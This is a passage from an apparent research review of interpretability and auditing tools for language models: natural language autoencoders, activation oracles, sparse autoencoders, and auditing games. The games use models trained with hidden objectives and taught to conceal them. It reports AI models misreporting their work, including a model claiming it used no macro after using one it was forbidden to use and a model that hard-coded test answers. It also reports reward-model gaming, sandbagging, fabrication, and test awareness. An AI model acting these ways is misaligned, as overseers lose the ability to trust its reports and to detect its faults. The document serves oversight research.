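Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study instead of the NLA. Additional training keeps chosen facts easy to read from the model's activations. New NLAs trained on the altered model stated those facts correctly and developed no codes. The remedy worked less well on a small pretrained language model, where the verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly less than half the time. An overseer would also have to choose the facts in advance, which gives up much of an NLA's advantage over a probe.

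### Why themes are more reliable than details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that this NLA's claims were accurate 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named things and 24 percent for details such as quotations.

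The training objective helps explain this pattern. Activations from passages about Korean history presumably lie close together, so the words "Korean history" get the reconstructor close to the right activation, and naming the wrong king adds little error. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, the reconstruction worsened most when the claim was true, less when it was false but related to the text, and least when it was false and unrelated. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

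Dingeto tested an NLA for a small open model by replacing 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 percent of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain. Probes also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many details may be missing from the activation. The verbalizer could then only guess them.

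Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise overseers to read descriptions for their themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because such claims are more often true. Descriptions read this way are good enough for an overseer who wants ideas about what to investigate. In one case, repeated references to Russian helped researchers find faulty training data. But an overseer who wants to know which file a model was thinking of deleting shouldn't rely on the file name in the description.

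The advice is based on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning are wrong as often.

### Editing a description to change what the model does

Researchers can test a claim about the model's reasoning by changing the claim and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally rhymes with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

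They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

and added it to the model's activation at the end of the line:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme didn't change.

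The successful edits show that the description picked out something that influences the rhyme. They are weaker evidence of a plan, since adding a direction for "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always answered with an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't add the word "odd" or any number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

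### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

NLAs may be most useful for detecting thoughts that a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Because nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed as expected. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response and counted the model as aware if an AI grader found a reference to a test in any of them. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

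The researchers first compared tests with real use. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5 percent of conversations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned suspecting a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive coding, 26 percent on a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users. With 50 descriptions per conversation, a false alarm in one description out of a thousand would flag about 5 percent of conversations. The low rate in ordinary use therefore suggests that false alarms are rare there.

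Next, they added or subtracted a direction for being tested, derived from contrasting prompts as in the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On all six tests, adding the direction raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.

Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. An exam question about identifying a chemical, for example, became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

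These results support using an NLA to compare one test with another, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects anything. A description that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model has no suspicion. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Descriptions from fifty random points can easily miss a short remark in a long response, and even the descriptions right next to the remark didn't mention a test.

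### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not make the reconstruction worse. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments.

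They apply it to the tests of evaluation awareness. The three manipulations show that some state differs between tests and real use, but that state might represent artificial wording or an exam format instead of a belief about being tested. This matters to an overseer because a model that reacts to artificial wording would treat a clumsily written real request like a test and would fail to recognise a well-written test.

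The objection is strongest for the comparison with real use and for the rewritten prompts, since both change the wording. It's weaker for the added direction, which came from prompts that differed in whether they announced a test. Subtracting that direction reduced mentions of testing even on unannounced tests, so the state seems to have something in common with being told about a test. But the direction could also affect a state that represents artificial wording. As with probes, real requests that look like tests would be a better check.

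Šekrst and Geld accept that editing a description can test an explanation and want such tests to become routine. If changing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, an overseer should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, she can add the resulting difference between reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. They also recommend reporting what identifies an activation separately from what supposedly explains it, so that readers can tell which part the reconstruction supports.

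Independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where overseers most need them. But an edit can test what a claim predicts about the model's behaviour, even if nobody can confirm that the model has the belief or goal. A correct prediction may be enough for an overseer deciding whether to release a model.

### Good reconstruction from false claims

Experiments have confirmed that a description can be mostly false and still allow good reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for a small open model. One started from Claude's normal summaries, and the other from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, yet 99.3 percent of the second NLA's claims were false or implausible. The first NLA was not very reliable either. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21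 percent to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning.

The false summaries still contained some useful information, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score. The model and the training set were small, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61.

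In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common in three open models as reconstruction improved. They also found that between 76 and 93 percent of the claims from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models had no support in the text or contradicted it, though some of these claims may be about what the model expects to come next, which the text can't confirm. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. The difference may come from the models, the training or the way each team judged claims.

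The same descriptions were also informative. An AI judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. Someone who cares only about measured help could therefore accept an NLA that makes many false claims if the overseer uses each description as a whole, but those claims are a much greater concern if the overseer acts on a single sentence.

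Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on the requirement that the reconstructor give one answer. Suppose activations point north, south, east or west equally often. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but it doesn't help a reconstructor that must choose a single direction. If all activations have length 1, the smallest average error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

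where μ is the average of all activations that fit the description. East and west cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no description at all. The verbalizer earns nothing for narrowing down the possibilities.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and rewards the verbalizer when its description helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points northeast, the original could have pointed north or east. With the description "east or west", the reconstructor can now work out that it pointed east, so the verbalizer earns a reward.

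With Flow-NLA, a smaller share of claims was unsupported or contradicted than with ordinary NLAs that the team trained on the same models: 72 versus 84 percent for Qwen, 61 versus 78 percent for Gemma, and 73 versus 81 percent for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as informative overall. This is a real improvement, but most claims still lacked support. The mathematics shows why the new reward can favour more informative descriptions, but it doesn't show why they should contain fewer false claims, and nothing in the reward checks a description against the text. AI judges also did all the scoring.

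### Human words for unfamiliar processes

Plain language has many words for human motives, such as "fear", "deceive" and "want power", but few for processes that occur only in neural networks. A verbalizer may therefore describe an unfamiliar process as the human motive it most resembles. The description might predict the model's behaviour in familiar situations, as everyday talk about people's motives often does, but fail in situations where the process and the motive lead to different behaviour. This objection rests on an argument about language, and no experiment has tested it directly.

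In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the NLA's descriptions at that point referred to deception. Earlier descriptions did not, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied mainly on that result. An overseer who read only the word "deception" could have inferred a much more alarming motive.

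Sometimes the motive given in an NLA explanation fits the behaviour well. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro (an automated script) after being told not to, and wrote in its work that it had used none. According to the NLA explanation, this statement was a way to mislead whoever graded the task. What the model wrote supports this reading, whether or not its internal process resembles a human intention to mislead.

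Reinforcement learning can remove some of the language that the first stage imposes. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner had Claude work a love of ancient Carthage into all its summaries. Only 0.6 percent of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Carthage after 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, probably because the references took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a word like "deception" may help the reconstructor identify an activation even if it describes the process badly, so the same training could preserve the word.

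Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods can find it in the activations. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model could have the same limitation. The penalty that keeps its text readable also makes it less likely to invent new words like "sentiment-M".

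## Whether readable output helps auditors find hidden behaviour

Researchers use auditing games to test whether a readout helps someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. Checking the readout's claims one at a time doesn't show this. In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The first group knows the answer, so it can count how often auditors succeed with and without a tool.

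Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models and to hide that it was doing so. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. Reward models make systematic errors, so a language model can raise its score by exploiting them instead of giving better answers.

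Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model's two stages of training. The first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could do damage, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

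To win the game, an auditor who notices the chocolate also has to establish its cause, which is that the model knows about these errors and exploits them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four teams of people looked for a model's hidden objective, and three found it. In another game it mentions, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Games with people are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer, so most later studies use AI auditors.

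### AI auditors and the training data

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an AI auditor chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The auditor solved the game 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. Because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent.

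The interpretability tool in this work was a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with named features. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented paper. The SAE may have worked mostly as a way to search the training data for incriminating passages. An SAE may also learn only concepts that appear often and directly in its training data, which would leave auditors without named features for the rest.

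### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle receives a prompt that contains a layer number, some placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h changes to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

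where v is an activation from the model under study. Scaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept activations of any size.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after the point an activation came from. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret, but Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on such models.

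One test used models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models secretly followed coded instructions, and the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including those that only prompt the model, such as having it continue a user's message that starts with "The secret is".

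In the secrecy tests, Karvonen and colleagues asked directly for the secret, so they had to know what kind of secret to ask about. An auditor who suspects nothing can't do that. In a fourth test, which needed less prior knowledge, they took the difference between a model's activations before and after harmful training and asked the oracle to describe "what is happening in this text". Its answers let an auditor identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, but not conclude that the model was misaligned.

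The oracles also output guesses when they lack the information to answer, since nothing in their training teaches them to express doubt. Leading questions can make this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that simple rewording changed scores by up to 10 percent. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

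### Natural language autoencoders in the same game

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the game about reward models and trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text that never mentioned the invented paper. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the earlier game. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Claude Opus 4.6's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. Opus then graded the reports.

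Anthropic reports that auditors who used the NLA without access to the target's training data found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time. Auditors without the NLA succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, but about seven in eight investigations that used it still failed.

In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the response. Some described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Both tools produced readable output about the right behaviour, but only the NLA supplied the concept that connected this behaviour to the other odd ones. The NLA helped auditors diagnose the odd behaviours much more than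 it helped detect them, since auditors who used it did not find significantly more of them.

Two features of the set-up made the task easier. First, the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained some information about the invented paper. One would audit a real model the same way, but it means the NLA's output may have come partly from its own weights rather than from the target's activations. Second, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases, but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

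NLAs raised the success rate when auditors could search all the training data. They didn't help when auditors could search only the data from the first stage, because those auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Auditors with only this data did better than those with all of it, who expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there.

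### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool that works on one model may fail on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it.

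Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had come up. Before any secrecy training, the models trained on conversations admitted the behaviour in response to about 9 percent of prompts, and the models trained on documents did so in response to about 51 percent. The weaker secrecy training used only examples of discreet answers. The stronger version also penalised confessions, and reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 percent respectively.

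The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. Three of the possible tools sample text from the target in unusual ways. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a text outside any conversation. In the assisted versions, a second model writes a wide range of inputs for the tool. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

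| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| The target's answers after steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the target's activations. The tools that do need it helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, where the auditor's average success rate was 46.9 percent with these tools and 40.2 percent with chat alone. On models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training, the rate was about 34 percent with or without them. Against the stronger secrecy training, these tools lowered the auditor's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points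 on average. Activation oracles were among the best of the tools that need activations, while SAEs helped little overall.

SAEs did help in some cases. On the model trained on documents with weaker secrecy, the auditor found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government pointed the auditor to the right subject, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either assisted prefilling or text completion.

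By contrast, no tool that reads activations helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. With assisted user sampling, the auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on the models with weaker secrecy training. When the target wrote messages as a user, some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated researchers from different companies.

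These rates measure how often the auditor found a hidden behaviour when every target had one and wrong guesses carried no penalty. A company auditing a real model would also need to know how often the auditor reports a serious fault in a sound model, and would have to check all ten guesses.

### From evidence to a verdict

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an auditor, by having a language model judge whether the output was informative about the planted behaviour. Some tools passed this test but didn't help the auditor, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Hindsight may explain part of the gap, since a judge that knows the answer can recognise clues that an auditor would have no reason to notice.

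The auditor never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. With the ordinary version of the tool, the auditor succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on behaviours that the assisted version reliably revealed in models trained on documents.

A tool can also draw attention away from better methods. When the auditor read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but found a behaviour about animal welfare only 37 times, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

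In other investigations, the auditor had the right evidence in plain words and misunderstood it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE revealed a closely related feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another target became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy.

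The auditor presumably has the concept of growing enthusiasm, so sharing the concept wasn't enough. It also had to pick this pattern out of many other observations as the one to report. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as AI agents improve.

### Training NLAs for audits

An NLA is trained to reconstruct activations, not to help with audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) therefore introduces tests that resemble an auditor's work. All of them use Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

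The first test concerns things a model can't or won't report. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen blog posts, old books and essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the descriptions revealed information that Qwen had but didn't use when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model could often have that model read the text instead.

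The second test is about why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chose the marked answer, it may have followed this hint, or it may have made the same mistake without it. They removed the hint to find out which, then tested whether a judge could use the NLA's description to tell the two cases apart.

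For the third, they gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up the missing fact without admitting it. They counted how often the descriptions indicated that Qwen was making something up, for example by mentioning "mock license records". On transcripts where Qwen had made nothing up, about 1 percent of descriptions wrongly indicated that it had.

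Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA in three ways. It received activations from 28 layers instead of one, as well as a weighted summary of earlier points in the text. In a short final stage of training, a judge also scored each description from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. If s is this score, the reward became

−‖h − ĥ‖² + β(s − 5)/4

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and β sets how much accuracy counts. The improved NLA did better on most of the tests and made fewer false claims, but was no better at detecting the influence of hints or the age of bloggers.

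Rewarding accuracy throughout training taught the NLA to avoid errors by being vague. Given a notice about a university's Korean language programme, it described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The ordinary NLA had named two universities, both wrong. The vague description is less likely to be wrong, but it gives an auditor less information.

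Long transcripts can be covered with fewer descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. Averaging over 64 tokens would cut the descriptions for a 10,000-token transcript from 10,000 to about 157, but information present at only one of those tokens then makes up 1/64 of the average. The best number of tokens to average therefore depends on the fault. In models with a secret word, signs of the word appeared mostly at the start of the answer, so averaging made it harder to find. Signs of fabrication ran through the whole invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the window extended beyond the passage.

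The NLAs' scores on every test rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, their reconstructions kept improving and they got better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at revealing the period of a book and how Qwen had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an NLA with limited space drops information that is useful to an auditor if other details help more with reconstruction. An overseer who chose the NLA with the best reconstructions could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

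### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In the auditing games, researchers planted the faults in every target. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead studied odd behaviours that nobody had intended. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag surprising responses. Claude then edited the prompts to find what caused each behaviour, and measured how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit.

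In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The script called randomNum(10, 2), which multiplies Math.random() by 10, rounds down and adds 2. Math.random() returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, so the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9, and this kind of error appeared in 26 of 30 responses.

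The parameters' names don't affect the arithmetic, but when the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, a drop of 83 percentage points. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of what the code does.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into a prediction task. A second AI, the predictor, sees the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 points. It then estimates the probability that the claim is true. To make each claim clearly true or false, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The claim about renaming the parameters counts as true.

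The predictor worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with named features. It could use the tool up to five times per claim. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictors achieved these AUCs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
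| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with any tool than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model, and for Opus with more tool calls or more points in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also had another Claude model tune each tool's instructions and settings overnight, but the tools still didn't help.

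The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, usually towards predicting that the edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only 3 (0.6 percent) had an explicit "X causes Y" statement in the NLA output that the predictor read. Reading the descriptions at every token would have raised this only to 1.2 percent. For the random number function, an NLA description might include parameter names and a range of numbers, but a predictor can already see both in the conversation. The prediction depends on whether Gemma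 got the range from the names.

Without that link, a readable description can support the wrong explanation. In one example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor had been right without the NLA, but with these descriptions it concluded that changing the default setting wouldn't affect the behaviour. The change actually eliminated it.

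The NLA did help in other cases. In one, Gemma misread a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising, and the predictor at first thought the surrounding code had misled Gemma. The NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation and contained nothing about the surrounding code. The predictor correctly inferred from this that Gemma had memorised the association.

Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs help with this exact task. Karvonen and colleagues regard it as a stand-in for questions that a prompt edit can't settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a behaviour. The task may put the tools at a disadvantage, because it selects behaviours whose causes are visible in the prompt, where a careful reader of the conversation does best. Still, if a tool can't identify these checkable causes, an overseer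 has little reason to trust its answers to questions that nobody can check.

Supporters of NLAs can reply that NLAs are mainly useful for generating hypotheses, not for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a Claude model's behaviour, including one where the model answered English prompts in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. But if models can guess these causes so easily without an NLA, an overseer has more use for a tool that helps her test which guess is right.

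### Planted and natural behaviours

The same three kinds of tool had all helped in auditing games, but none of them helped here. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planted behaviours leave unusual traces. If a model represents "moon" when nothing in the conversation concerns the moon, an auditor can guess that "moon" is the secret word. In the random number case, the names that cause the error are in the prompt, so finding them in the activations is not surprising.

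Research on how training changes a model's weights supports this explanation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) subtracts the model's weights before such training from its weights after, and keeps only the strongest component of the difference. This isolates the planted behaviour, which suggests that the training concentrates its effect in very few directions. A fault that arises during ordinary training on varied data may be spread more widely and harder to find.

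But some planted behaviours are also hard to find. In AuditBench, tools that read activations helped on models trained on documents but not on those trained on conversations, at least with the weaker secrecy training. The documents describe the behaviour, while the conversations only demonstrate it, and a readout may be more likely to contain a behaviour's name if the model has learned a description of it. Tools that only sample text also helped most on models trained on documents, so this advantage isn't specific to readouts.

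The tasks also differ. In a game, the auditor doesn't know what the behaviour is, and a single word can be enough to suggest where to look. In the prediction task, the behaviour and a possible cause are given, and only the link between them is missing. An auditing game with natural faults, or a prediction task with planted ones, would help separate the two explanations.

### What readability explains

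In all these studies, the auditors and predictors received words: SAE labels, an oracle's answers, NLA descriptions or text from the target itself. Readability therefore can't explain why only some tools helped. "Chocolate in recipes" and "known reward model biases" are equally easy to read, but only the second identified the cause. In the prediction task, the output nearly always included the relevant concepts but almost never the relation between them.

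These studies don't show that readability is unnecessary, because none of them included an unreadable version of the same output. The comparison of named and numbered features suggested for the sparrow experiment would work here too. AuditBench would suit this comparison because an AI auditor can investigate each target many times without remembering the answer.

The overseers in these studies were language models, except for the teams in the human games, and language models also did most of the grading. A person might have recognised the growing enthusiasm that Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook for sycophancy, or might have stopped reading before reaching it. Even language models respond differently to the same tool. With the NLA, Gemini's AUC fell by 0.139, while Opus's and GPT-5.5's each fell by less than 0.01.

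## Whether finding and fixing a fault requires a concept for it

The auditors in the games above knew that something was hidden in their target, but an overseer who checks an ordinary model may not know whether it has a fault. She might need a concept to notice the fault, to judge that it is a fault, or to remove it. A drop in accuracy might alert her to the duck classifier's fault before she thinks of water. She needs some knowledge of ducks to decide that water is a bad reason to label a photograph "duck". Training on more photographs of ducks on lawns might then fix the model without anyone looking inside it.

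### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Suppose an engineer receives a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, and the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert an engineer who has no reason to suspect such a tag. They trained faulty models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each model, they added an artificial signal to one class of training images: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

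To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that lacked it. They called a model faulty if this switched its answer to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if each signal did so less than 10 percent of the time. They then tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer.

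When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps mostly highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. The sound model's heatmaps also resembled the ideal map for the tag (0.46 to 0.61), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it.

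TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts. But when they tested only for things a radiologist would look at, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. They also tried a method that generates its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

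They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants learned beforehand which spurious signals to watch for, and others did not. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
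|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty models only when the shortcut was visible and they had both seen TCAV scores and known what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm visible shortcuts the user already suspects, but are unreliable for finding unsuspected ones.

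The ratings also support a slightly more favourable reading. Among people who had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the rating of faulty models from 4 to 3. With heatmaps and TCAV, sound models kept their 4, so these people did distinguish the two to some extent. With TCAV, sound models were rated one point higher than faulty ones whether or not people had a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so people rejected the faulty models instead of being undecided about them. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle whether this reading is right, and an undecided overseer may still let a faulty model into use.

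People test few concepts partly because TCAV needs example images for each one. Nicolson developed a version that derives a concept's direction from a written phrase, so an engineer can try a long list and see which phrases score highest for each class. He used it to debug a chest X-ray model and to look for trojans, which are shortcuts deliberately planted in a classifier. Testing each concept takes less work this way, but someone still has to put the right one on the list.

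### When the right concept gives the wrong answer

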